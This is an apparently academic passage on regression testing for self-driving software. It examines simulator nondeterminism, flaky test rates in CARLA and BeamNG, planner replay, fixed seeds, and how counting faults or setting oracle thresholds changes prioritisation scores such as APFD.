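After an edit to conventional code, such as a planner's rules for overtaking, most of the history stays usable. The coverage record shows which drives ran the edited code, and those should go first. Past failures and running times remain good guides for the rest. Jiang and colleagues argue that regression testing assumes changes have local effects, which is not true of autonomous systems, where a small edit can affect perception, planning and control in turn. These wider effects make it hard to predict what will go wrong in a drive that runs the edited code. They matter less for choosing the drives, because a drive that never runs that code should go as before, apart from chance.

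Retraining one module of a modular system affects every drive that uses it, but the team can still use the boundaries between modules to prioritise tests. If only the traffic-light detector is new, the team can run the old and new detectors on stored images and compare their outputs, as in the replays that Deng and colleagues used. If the detector now reports green for a red light, that is a good reason to run that junction early. The team also needs to sort old failures by cause. If the car left the road because the unchanged planner took a bend too fast, it will probably do so again. If it ran a red light because the old detector missed the signal, the new detector may have fixed the problem or moved it to another junction.

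A retrained end-to-end network has no such boundaries, so the team cannot assign old failures to a part that stayed the same. The team can still use the scenarios, their approximate running times and the diversity measures calculated from road shape. The old verdicts are only a forecast, and the team should check its accuracy before relying on it. SDC-Scissor's predictions became worse than guessing when Birchler and colleagues applied them from one driver to another, although two versions of one network should be more alike than those two drivers.

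For the check, suppose the team reruns a random sample of 200 old scenarios, of which the old network failed 30 and passed 170. If the new network fails 18 of the 30 and 9 of the 170, scenarios that the old network failed have a 60% chance of failing again, and those it passed have about a 5% chance of failing. Running old failures first would then find failures quickly. The nine new failures, 4.5% of the sample, are candidates for negative flips, though some may be due to chance. If the new network failed about the same share of both groups, the old verdicts would be useless for ordering, and the team could use diversity and cost instead.

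The experiments on Apollo, BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI offer little help in estimating these figures, because none of them ordered drives across successive versions of a learned driver. They cannot show how useful a test result from one version is for testing the next.

A simulator update makes old test verdicts doubtful even if the driving system has not changed, because the tests no longer run under the same conditions. New tyre physics could change how fast a car can take a bend, and new lighting could change what a camera-based network detects. The road shapes stay the same, but running times need to be measured again because rendering may take more or less time.

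If the team updates the simulator and retrains the network in the same week, either change could cause a new failure. The team can separate the two causes by first running the old network in the new simulator, on at least a sample of the tests, and comparing the new network's results with those. It should also record the simulator version with every verdict, so that anyone who later uses the verdicts to order tests can distinguish simulator changes from network changes.

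## One verdict or a probability of failure

The fourth premise is that a test always gives the same verdict on the same version of the system, so a drive that passed last night should pass again today. Huai, Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in *DeFT* (2026). The modular driving system Apollo had to get round a stationary vehicle near a junction where another car was waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, Apollo stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it drew alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the car. The scenario's failure probability is about 20%, which a single verdict of "pass" or "fail" can't express.

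### Where the variation comes from

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin distinguish the randomness that a simulator's developers intend from the randomness they don't. For example, developers may make a simulated laser scanner drop some of its weakest readings, to imitate the disturbances that real sensors suffer, or make background cars choose their actions with probabilities estimated from human drivers. These choices come from a random number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so the tester can repeat them.

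Unintended randomness comes largely from the order in which a computer does its work. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine, and game developers care more about speed than about exact repetition. The engine splits its work into threads, tasks that run side by side, and the operating system schedules them from moment to moment.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone is repeatable, though people often blame it for differences between simulation runs. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, but each gives the same answer every time. The result varies only if the order of the additions varies, which can happen when several threads contribute to one sum.

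The computer's speed can also affect the simulation. Many games advance their physics by the time it took to draw the last frame, so a busy computer takes bigger steps. Testers can prevent this by fixing the step, for instance at 0.05 seconds, and using synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the tester's program before each update. Sometimes the scenario itself changes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA cannot place a pedestrian where someone else already is, so a run may have fewer pedestrians than the tester requested.

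The driving system can also add variation, but its neural networks are seldom the cause, because a trained network with fixed weights mostly multiplies matrices. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) detected no variation in the networks of two learned drivers when they ran the networks on their own.

Timing between modules is a more likely source of variability. Alcon, Brando and colleagues, in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*, describe how Apollo's modules exchange messages and run asynchronously. A scene with more objects takes longer to process, so the planner may start from an older message, and a new message can replace an unread one. A small delay can grow as it passes from module to module.

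Some networks are random by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a robot arm whose network turns random noise into movements, so the same camera image can produce different actions. Driving planners based on diffusion models also start from noise. Fixing the seed can make that noise repeatable, but it has no effect on thread timing.

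### How centimetres become a collision

Small differences between runs often disappear. A car two centimetres left of its lane centre steers slightly to the right, and the run turns out much the same. The differences grow when the driver has to make a choice. Suppose the ego car turns left across traffic only if the next oncoming car is at least four seconds away. If the oncoming car is doing 15 metres per second, the cut-off is 60 metres. The ego car turns if the distance is 60.1 metres and waits if it is 59.9 metres. The two runs differ by only 20 centimetres at that moment, but a few seconds later the ego car is on a different road in each. A neural network has no written cut-off, but it can switch between going and waiting just as abruptly.

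Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin filmed a case like this for an earlier study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025). The ego car and a red car meet at a four-way junction in CARLA. In one run they block each other and neither can move. In another the ego car gets through safely, and in a third it hits the red car. In a fourth it gets stuck, tries to force its way out and hits both the red car and a motorcyclist.

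For the newer study, Osikowicz and colleagues compared every set of sensor readings and every driving command across repeated runs. The runs diverged in all 220 of their CARLA scenarios. In 217 of them, the first difference appeared within the first three sets of readings, or about a tenth of a second. Because the readings differed before the commands did, the researchers attribute the divergence to the way the simulator sets up the scenario. This explanation is convincing for the start of a run, but the comparison can't rule out that the driver adds randomness later, because once the readings differ, the commands would differ anyway.

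They also scored how similar two runs remained by multiplying together the similarities of all the readings and commands so far. In CARLA the product fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but in MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after 120 seconds. The CARLA figure sounds worse than it is, because 12 seconds contain 480 sets of readings and commands, and if each set is 99.5% alike across the two runs, the product is about 9%.

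### Variation with no driver at all

Chance and colleagues left out the driving system to measure how much variation comes from the simulator itself. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed points through a T-junction in CARLA, and the researchers ran each of six tests 1,000 times. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at every tenth of a second and reported the largest. They also loaded the computer with other work, up to 95% of its capacity.

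| Test | Largest deviation, all data | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | almost zero | almost zero |

A collision multiplied the variation. About five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, a second car not involved in the crash also began to vary. The first crash already settles the verdict on a "no collision" test, but the later variation can change a count of collisions. Chance and colleagues advise testers to end a run at the first crash and to keep the computer's load at or below 75%.

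Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 cm. A tester who made ten runs would have had only a 3% chance of seeing a deviation that large.

These cars followed fixed paths and made no decisions. With a driving system in the loop, a difference of one centimetre can change whether the car goes or waits.

### Changed measurements and changed verdicts

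Amini and colleagues added the driving systems. They distinguish two kinds of flakiness, both based on a measurement such as the smallest distance between the ego car and any other vehicle. If repeated runs of a test give the values f₁ to fₙ, then

soft flakiness = largest value − smallest value

A test is hard flaky if some of the values pass and others fail. If a distance of 0.5 metres or less counts as a failure, a test with distances of 0.45 and 0.55 metres is hard flaky, even though its soft flakiness is only 0.1 metres. A test with distances of 3 and 9 metres has a soft flakiness of 6 metres but is not hard flaky, because both values pass. The fourth premise is false only for hard flaky tests.

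The researchers ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four set-ups. In a fifth, with the end-to-end driver Transfuser, they used only 100 tests because each run took 12 minutes. Pylot is a modular system with neural networks, and the other drivers come with the simulators. The table shows the share of tests that were hard flaky.

| Requirement | CARLA autopilot | Pylot in CARLA | Transfuser in CARLA | BeamNG.AI in traffic | BeamNG.AI on an empty road |
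|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6% | 1% | 40% | 67% | 1% |
| Keep clear of vehicles | 7% | 6% | 4% | 74% | – |
| Keep clear of objects and pavements | 16% | 0% | 0% | 33% | – |
| Reach the destination | 4% | 0% | 0% | 23% | – |

For comparison, Amini and colleagues cite a report from Google that almost 16% of its 4.2 million software tests were flaky.

Pylot's 6% is low because few of its tests failed at all. When each of 1,000 tests was run ten times, Pylot came too close to another vehicle at least once in 66 of them. If these are the same tests as in the table, which seems likely, 64 of the 66 also passed at least once, so nearly every failing test was flaky. Running each test only once exposed 19 failures. The same comparison is impossible for CARLA's autopilot because its printed counts contradict each other. They imply that 579 tests failed every time, yet running each test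 once found no failures.

Pylot's two zeros are no evidence of stability either, because it never failed those requirements.

Amini and colleagues also conclude that a modular driver is less flaky than an end-to-end one, perhaps because its conventional controller smooths out small errors. The table supports this for lane keeping, where the modular driver's rate is 1% and the end-to-end driver's is 40%. For keeping clear of vehicles, however, the end-to-end driver, Transfuser, had a slightly lower rate. BeamNG's rates may be high partly because testers could not control its traffic lights or the types of other vehicles.

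### Spotting flaky tests from one run

Running every test ten times took about 39 days of simulation for Pylot alone. Amini and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from its settings and the measurements from a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores were 85% for the CARLA autopilot, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG.AI in traffic.

These classifiers predict soft flakiness, so a test they flag may still pass every time. A high F1 also means less where soft flakiness was common. For CARLA's autopilot, at least 64% of the tests counted as flaky, so labelling every test flaky would give an F1 of at least 78%. For BeamNG.AI, it would give at least 81%. The Pylot result is much stronger, because labelling every test flaky would give at most 59% there, and running each test twice and comparing the measurements gave 61%.

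A team would still have to run each test in a training set many times to get the labels. The researchers also expect a classifier to work only for the simulator and driver it was trained on, so the team would need to check it again after retraining the driver.

### What the 43.6% counts

The newer study by Osikowicz and colleagues reports the highest published rate of scenarios with varying results for an end-to-end driver in a standard benchmark. They tested TransFuser++, which steers using a camera and a laser scanner, on the 220 short scenarios of Bench2Drive, each built around one dangerous event such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran every scenario ten times, and the result varied between runs in 96 of them (43.6%).

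"Varied" here means that the number of violations of any safety requirement changed between runs. A drive with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky, although a "no collision" oracle would fail it every time. In one of the paper's flakiest scenarios, a car cuts in front of the ego car on a motorway. They collide in every run, but sometimes the crash is severe and ends the drive, and sometimes it is mild and the ego car finishes its route. If a test passes only when it has no violations, at most 43.6% of the 220 scenarios switched between pass and fail, but the paper doesn't report the exact share.

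Counts of driving too slowly and of hitting other vehicles varied most. Red-light violations hardly varied, and stop-sign violations didn't vary at all. Part of the variation in collisions may come from the oracle, because this version of CARLA has a known defect in how it detects them. A car could then drive the same way twice and get different verdicts.

In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. But the driver there was a small network that takes laser distances, not images, as input, and the scenarios were randomly assembled roads with ordinary traffic. The gap between 43.6% and 0.3% therefore reflects differences in the driver and the scenarios as well as the simulator. Similarly, in the 2025 study, 31.3% of 128 longer CARLA scenarios varied, while none did in MetaDrive.

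### Replaying the planner alone

Huai and colleagues found that the planning module in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source system, always produces the same path from the same input. Whole drives still vary because the planner receives slightly different input each time.

Researchers used eight tools to generate 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision on the first run. Only 471 of those, or 72%, ended in a collision in all nine reruns. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions. The 28% that didn't always recur is not a flakiness rate for the whole suite, because the researchers selected these scenarios for having failed on the first run. The count therefore leaves out scenarios that passed on the first run but would have failed later.

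Their method, DeFT, turns one flaky drive into repeatable tests of the planner:

1. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a simulated drive.
2. For each path that the planner produced, it works out which messages the planner had probably received by then. The newest message is the likeliest candidate, but delivery delays mean it isn't always the right one.
3. It feeds those messages to the planner alone and keeps them as a test if the new path closely matches the recorded one.
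4. It marks the path that led to the collision as faulty. A later version of the planner fails if it still produces that path.

Huai and colleagues' method exactly reproduced 97% of about 231,000 recorded paths, whereas simulating the drives again reproduced about 0.5%. For all 658 collisions, the method reproduced the faulty path every time. Reproducing a failure took 44% to 78% less time than with full simulations, depending on the tool that generated the scenarios.

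A team that has just changed the planner can use this method to check quickly for known failures. But the recorded traffic can't react, so the test passes as soon as the planner leaves the old path, even if the new path leads to a different crash that only a full simulation would reveal. The method suits Apollo because its planner consists mainly of hand-written rules. An end-to-end network has no separate planner to isolate. A team could replay stored images through the network, but retraining would probably shift every path a little, and the team would have to decide how large a shift counts as a repair.

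Shortening a drive may help too. Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to cause the failure, and the shorter tests often reproduced it more reliably. They worked with lifts, a small rover and the robot arm, but a shorter drive should also leave less time for two runs to diverge.

### Fixing the seed

Fixing the random seed, as many testers would, nearly eliminates flakiness in MetaDrive, but flakiness remains in CARLA and BeamNG. Amini and colleagues measured their flakiness rates for those two simulators in synchronous mode, with the random seeds and settings they could control fixed.

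Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, likewise report that a fixed traffic seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, so they treat runs as independent draws even when they share a seed.

Better engineering may solve this part of the problem. If most of the variation in CARLA starts during scenario setup, its developers can look for the cause there, and they say the latest release handles traffic more predictably. But two difficulties would remain even if a simulator always produced the same run from the same seed.

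A fixed seed shows only one of the possible outcomes. If a scenario has a 20% probability of failure, a randomly chosen seed has an 80% chance of producing a pass, and the test will then pass every night until something changes. The verdict is repeatable, but it gives no more information about the risk than a single run without a fixed seed.

The other difficulty arises when the driver changes, which is when regression testing matters. The same seed guarantees the same traffic only until the new driver first behaves differently from the old one. Suppose the traffic program takes the next random number from its sequence each time a car decides whether to change lanes. If the new driver reaches a junction half a second later than the old one, the other cars make their decisions in a different order and get different numbers. Giving each car its own sequence would help, but the cars would still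 react to the ego car's new position.

This can produce false alarms. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 20% probability of failure with both the old and the new network, and the two outcomes are unrelated, the old network passes and the new one fails in about 160 of them (0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000). These look like negative flips, although the new network is no worse. If a fixed seed controls the simulator's randomness, the outcomes may be partly related and the number smaller, but nobody has measured by how much for retrained drivers.

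Fixed seeds are still useful because they let a developer watch the same failure again. Running both versions with the same few seeds also gives them the same starting traffic, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

### Treating variation as part of the test

The opposite response is to accept the variation and measure it. Real traffic never repeats exactly, and a car that hits someone in one of five nearly identical drives has a fault worth finding. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and judged that only one showed something physically impossible, a road that vanished beneath the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as the car stopping in one run and driving on in another.

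Researchers who compare driving networks in CARLA already repeat their tests. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains each design three times, evaluates each resulting network nine times, and reports the average. An average is enough to rank designs, but it doesn't show which scenarios fail only occasionally. Bulat and colleagues keep that information by narrowing the gap between two parked cars step by step and estimating, for each width, the probability that a driver attempts the gap and the probability that it gets through without contact.

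The weakness of this response is that unintended variation doesn't correspond to anything on a real road. In Chance and colleagues' experiments, the cars' paths varied more when the computer was busier. A team that saves money by packing more simulations onto each machine could therefore change its own failure probabilities, and then wrongly conclude that the driving system had got worse.

A sounder approach is to suppress unintended randomness as far as possible and add randomness the team has chosen. The team would fix the time step, leave the computer some spare capacity and end each run at the first crash. It would then vary things that vary on the road, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers, and record the seed for each run. The failure probability would show how often the car fails across a known range of conditions.

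Delays inside the driving system need separate treatment. A real car running Apollo also has late and dropped messages, so removing them from the simulation could hide real failures. Ideally, the delays in the simulation would match those of the computer in the car.

### Where one verdict is nearly enough

The assumption that a test always gives the same verdict comes closest to holding for lane keeping on an empty road. In that set-up, 9 of Amini and colleagues' 1,000 tests changed verdict, although about 13% showed noticeable soft flakiness. Birchler and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky in a similar set-up and removed them from their results. The prioritisation competition uses the same kind of road test, so a single recorded verdict is a reasonable basis for scoring.

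Evaluations without a closed loop can be exactly repeatable. NAVSIM, for example, is a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes. According to *CLOVER* (2026), its official evaluation always gives the same result for a given network and set of scenes. The drawback is that the network never has to respond to the consequences of its own driving.

Some drivers also behave consistently in CARLA when the obstacle stands still. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars too close together for the ego car to pass between them with a safe margin. They tested seven drivers in 12 runs each, using four gap widths and three traffic seeds. The widest gap, 2.07 metres, was slightly wider than the 1.84-metre ego car, and one driver got through it without contact. Three drivers stopped in all 12 runs, and two hit the parked cars in all 12. One of the three that always stopped was a version of TransFuser++,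 the driver whose results varied in so many Bench2Drive scenarios.

The measurements from a single run can help a tester guess which verdicts to trust. A car that stays three metres from everything is usually less likely to crash on the next run than one that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres. But a wide margin in one run doesn't rule out a crash in the next. In the Apollo scenario with the red light, the car stopped far behind the waiting vehicle in most runs and drove into it in the others.

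## Faults, failures and failing tests

Even a verdict that never changes doesn't explain why a drive failed. Calculating APFD and APFDc requires knowing how many faults there are and which test first reveals each one, so both metrics depend on the fifth premise, that testers can trace failures to countable faults. Researchers who study ordinary software usually satisfy this premise by starting from known faults. Those who study driving systems often count every failing test as a separate fault, which can change the test order that looks best.

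### Where a list of faults comes from

Known faults have three main sources. Seeded faults are defects that a person puts into a working program by hand. Mutants are copies of a program that a tool has changed slightly, for example by replacing < with ≤. Researchers can also use real bugs that developers have repaired, from a collection such as Defects4J, which stores Java programs before and after each repair.

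All three sources provide a faulty version and a correct one. A test that passes on the correct version and fails on the faulty one reveals the fault. Repeating this comparison for each fault fills in the table of tests and faults used to calculate APFD. If one seeded fault makes 50 tests fail, only the first of them to run affects the score.

The source of the faults matters even for ordinary software. In *Using controlled numbers of real faults and mutants*, Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018) found that reordered suites took longer to detect real faults than to detect mutants, and concluded that mutants are not a good substitute for real faults. APFD scores also varied widely when a program had only one fault. If a single test in a long suite reveals that fault, a random order is equally likely to put the test anywhere, so APFD has a standard deviation of about 0.29. With ten faults,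 each revealed by a different test, the standard deviation falls to about 0.09.

Seeding faults also works for the conventional code in a driving system. Deng and colleagues altered Apollo's C++ files one at a time, so they knew which fault they were looking for.

### One failing road, one fault

When a car leaves the road with its software unaltered, the tester has no correct version to compare it with. In their work on prioritisation, Birchler and colleagues therefore count each failing road that a test order reaches as one detected fault. Aryan and colleagues do the same in the prioritisation competition. If a wrong friction coefficient in Driver.AI made the car slide off 500 roads, that one error would count as 500 faults.

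Suppose a suite has 200 road tests of equal length, and 50 of them fail. In 45 of the failures, the car takes the same kind of sharp bend too fast. The other five each have a different cause, such as low sun or a faded lane marking, so there are six causes in all. Order X starts with 40 of the 45 bend failures. Order Y starts with one failure from each of the six causes. In both orders, the remaining tests follow in random order.

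The positions of the 40 early failures in order X add up to 820. The other ten failures come at position 120.5 on average, which adds 1,205. If every failing test counts as a fault, the expected APFD is therefore 1 − 2,025/(200 × 50) + 1/400 = 0.800. The table gives the expected scores for both ways of counting.

| What counts as a fault | Order X | Order Y | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 50 failing tests | 0.800 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
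| Each of the six causes | 0.500 | 0.985 | 0.580 |

Order X does much better on the usual score. But after 40 tests, a developer using that order has 40 recordings of the same mistake and no failures from the other five causes. Order X is worse than a random order when judged by the number of causes found. *DeepGD* (2023), which presents a method for selecting test images, similarly argues that a set of tests with fewer failures can be more informative if the failures have more distinct causes.

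A good tool for predicting which roads will fail learns that long straights followed by sharp bends are dangerous, and puts all such roads first, as in order X. ITEP4SDC's near-perfect APFD in the competition therefore doesn't show how many different problems it would reveal. The usual score is also unfair to diversity methods, because avoiding repeats doesn't improve it. This may partly explain why the most diverse orders in Birchler and colleagues' experiments scored badly.

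### What a fault could be in a trained network

In ordinary software, the lines a programmer had to change to make a repair usually identify the fault. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't identify a particular defect. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) calls the notion of a fault in neural networks "elusive".

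The fault might lie in the training data. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment that created such a fault on purpose. Researchers trained a network on pictures of castles and palaces, labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, and checked that the network had learned to judge by the sky. A driving network could similarly learn to expect pedestrians only at crossings if its training data showed them nowhere else. Defining a fault this way helps with repair, because the remedy is to collect better data. It is much less useful for counting faults, because any data set lacks countless situations. A lack of pedestrians away from crossings could be one fault, or separate faults for children, adults and people in the dark.

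Wrong labels in the training data are easier to count. If someone marked a red light as green, a reviewer can find the image and correct it, much as a programmer corrects a line of code. But one wrong label among a million may have no effect on how the car drives. To show that a wrong label caused a particular crash, the team would have to retrain the network without it, and even then any difference in driving might be due to chance.

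A bad training choice can also cause failures, for instance if developers shrink the camera images until distant traffic lights cover only a few pixels. Such a choice is often a single decision in ordinary code that developers can reverse, but it can affect everything the network does. If it causes all 50 failures, m is 1 and any order that starts with a failing test gets a nearly perfect score.

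For testers, the most practical definition of a fault is a region of similar inputs that the network handles badly, such as sharp bends after long straights. Testers can look for these regions without access to the training data, and developers can respond by collecting more examples of the same kind. However, a region shows where the network fails but not why, and its borders depend on how the tester measures similarity. Driving failures also may not form neat regions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that five of eight openly available driving systems could pass a difficult version of a manoeuvre and fail an easier one.

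*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects more generally that no trained network can guarantee a correct answer for every input, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the network has a bug. This is a reasonable view of one misread image among thousands. A collision is still unacceptable, but on this view a tester can be certain that a failure occurred without being able to name a fault.

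### Grouping failures

Most attempts to count faults in networks use the region definition. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults in an image classifier as follows:

1. They pass each misclassified image through VGG-16, a network trained on millions of photographs, to get 512 numbers that describe what is in the image.
2. They add two more numbers, for the correct class and the wrong class that the tested network chose.
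3. They compress these numbers into fewer dimensions while trying to keep similar images close together.
4. An algorithm finds dense groups of images and sets isolated ones aside as noise. Each group counts as one fault.

A small network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 1,215 test images, and the method found 85 groups among them. Across six combinations of networks and data sets, there were about 8 to 20 misclassified images for every group.

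To check whether the groups were meaningful, the researchers took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. For each group, they retrained the network with 85% of the group's images added to the training data, then tested it on the other 15%. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the held-out images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups.

The difference is large enough to show that the groups help in deciding what to repair. It is weaker evidence that each group has a single cause, because training on some images tends to help with similar ones even without a shared cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues think the improvement in other groups may come from related faults. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain some of it, since the original network got all these images wrong.

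Later studies have used the same method to avoid counting repeats. *CAFD* (2026) calls it "highly misleading" to use failure rates to compare the fault-finding ability of test selection methods. Counting groups also credits diversity methods for what they are designed to do. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that more varied sets of images tended to reveal more groups, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.3 in one series of tests. They found no correlation between the number of groups and neuron coverage.

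For drives, a tester has to compare whole sequences of events. *Dynasto* (2026) first removes near-identical failures and then groups the rest into "failure modes". It gives each moment of a drive a code for the kind of event taking place, so two cases of a car cutting in count as similar even if the cars' positions differ slightly. In the example with six causes, such a method would probably put the 45 bends together. It might also group crashes that look alike but have different causes, such as late braking caused by a missed pedestrian and late braking caused by a slow planner.

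### Mutating a trained network

Mutation provides a list of known changes without any grouping. A tester can make copies of a trained network, alter some weights in each, and see which tests give a different result on each copy. Each copy then counts as one fault in the table.

It is hard to tell whether these artificial faults resemble the ones that training produces. *TEASMA* (2023) uses mutation to judge whether a set of test images is good enough, but to check that mutation works, it still needs Aghababaeyan and colleagues' groups to estimate the real faults. It can't count wrong answers instead, because two sets with equally many wrong answers may reveal different numbers of faults.

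Running time is another obstacle for simulated drives. A table with 100 mutants would require running the whole suite 100 times, which would take 10,600 hours for the 106-hour suite of Driver.AI tests.

### Building tests around one cause

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with one known failure and creates new scenarios that should fail for the same reason. The result is a family of tests that a team can run again after changing the driving system. The method has four steps:

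1. A large language model drafts an explanation of the failure from the scenario, the recorded drive and the oracle's result. The explanation becomes a "root-cause pattern", which lists who was involved, how they interacted, which rule the car broke and which conditions the new tests must keep.
2. The language model proposes variations, such as different weather or a different position for another car.
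3. Ordinary code turns each proposal into exact coordinates and rejects impossible ones.
4. The simulator runs the new scenario, and reviewers judge from the video and other records whether the original cause is still present.

In one example, the car collided with another road user in its path. When the language model was given only the information that the failure was a collision, it produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light. When given the root-cause pattern, it produced another collision of the original kind.

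Cao and colleagues tested the method on the modular driving system Autoware in CARLA. They used DriveFuzz, a tool that repeatedly alters scenarios to find failures. The car broke at least one rule in 169 of 1,000 runs, and they chose 30 of these failures. Six language models each created one new scenario per failure, first with the root-cause pattern and then with only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure.

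| Result for 180 new scenarios | With root-cause pattern | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The car broke at least one rule | 94 | 87 |
| Reviewers confirmed the same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Reviewers fully or partly confirmed it | 99 | 80 |

The last row can exceed the first because a scenario may repeat the dangerous interaction without the car breaking a rule. The gain in fully confirmed cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104), while the gain in the broader count is more convincing (p = 0.011). Both calculations treat the 180 pairs of scenarios as independent, but the pairs come from only 30 failures, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

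The method also did worse on original failures that involved a collision, where it would matter most. Reviewers confirmed the same cause in only 8 of 72 new scenarios with the pattern, compared with 11 of 72 without it. For nine of the 30 failures, none of the six language models produced a confirmed case. Feeding the results back to one of the models for up to four more rounds solved three of the nine. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which were well behind the best available by late 2026, so newer ones might do better.

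For counting faults, the most important result is the gap between 94 and 65. Even when the researchers designed a scenario to repeat a failure, the car could break a rule without clear evidence of the same cause. Two failures that merely have the same label, such as "collision", are even less certain to share a cause. The judgements are also uncertain, because two doctoral students made them from records that were sometimes incomplete. Cao and colleagues also seem to have run each new scenario only once, so ordinary variation in CARLA may have hidden some failures.

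With such families, a team could run one test from each family early and the rest later. After repairing a fault, it could run the whole family to see whether the repair works in other weather or traffic.

### When the threshold decides

Any count of faults also depends on the oracle. Birchler and colleagues' prioritisation study sets a two-metre limit, so a car that strays 1.95 metres from the centre of its lane passes and one that strays 2.05 metres fails, although they drive almost identically. In a lane four metres wide, a car two metres from the centre has half its body over the line, so a stricter tester would fail both.

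Moving the threshold changes m and can change which order scores best. Storing the largest distance from the lane centre for every drive is therefore worthwhile, because the team can then recalculate the scores for several thresholds without running more simulations. If an order scores best only at a threshold of exactly two metres, its lead is weak evidence that it is better.

A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues describe a test in which a car approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. It passes whether it recognises the light or ignores all traffic lights. They call this error false acceptance. The opposite error, false rejection, occurs when a test demands something the car could not reasonably do.

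### Collisions that are not the car's fault

False rejection is common when a tool searches for crashes without checking who caused them. Li and colleagues collected the following counts from earlier studies.

| Source of the scenarios | Collisions | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer, a search tool | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a driving benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |
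| Other cars on random paths at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

These are judgements about responsibility, but a collision that is someone else's fault can still be avoidable. A good driver often brakes for a car that cuts in illegally, so a tester who discarded all 151 AV-Fuzzer collisions might lose some useful tests.

Testers can identify some collisions that no driver could prevent by calculating the car's minimum stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v with friction coefficient μ needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 0.8, that is about 14 metres, even with no reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and the car has no room to swerve, it can't avoid a collision. The tester still has to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly, for instance because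 parked cars blocked its view.

Impossible tests are especially harmful when tests are ordered by failure history. A scenario that no driver can pass fails on every version, so an order that starts with recent failures runs it first every night. The scenario also raises the score of any order that runs it early, even though no change to the driving system could make it pass.

### What people consider unsafe

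*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared lane-keeping verdicts with people's safety ratings. Fifty participants experienced simulated drives in BeamNG.tech and CARLA, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rated the drives' safety from 1 to 5. They generally rated passing drives as safer than failing ones, so the lane-keeping oracle captured something people care about.

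But the pass or fail verdict missed important differences in safety. Among drives that failed, participants rated those with obstacles as much less safe than those without. One participant wrote that the car "was driving well" and left the road only at the end. Birchler and colleagues also give examples of plainly unsafe drives that pass because the car stays in its lane. In one, the car ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h and heads towards solid roadside posts. In another, it runs a red light.

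Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. Participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed, even though the car still steered itself and could crash. The study used only two road tests for the ratings, one with obstacles and one without, so it can't show whether two metres is a sensible limit. A team could get better evidence by asking people to judge many drives close to that limit.

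### When counting failing tests is fair

Counting failing tests is the right way to estimate how often a system fails. Li and colleagues distinguish such statistical evaluation from the search for root causes. Suppose a team draws 1,000 scenarios at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and 50 fail. The estimated failure rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If 45 of the failures involve the same kind of bend, all 45 should be counted, because the car will often meet such bends.

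The estimate is valid only if the scenarios are a representative sample. SensoDat's 39% failure rate is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary roads, because the generators searched for roads that would make the car fail. Prioritisation also biases the estimate if testing stops early, because the drives judged most likely to fail are run first. The team then needs a separate random sample to estimate the true rate.

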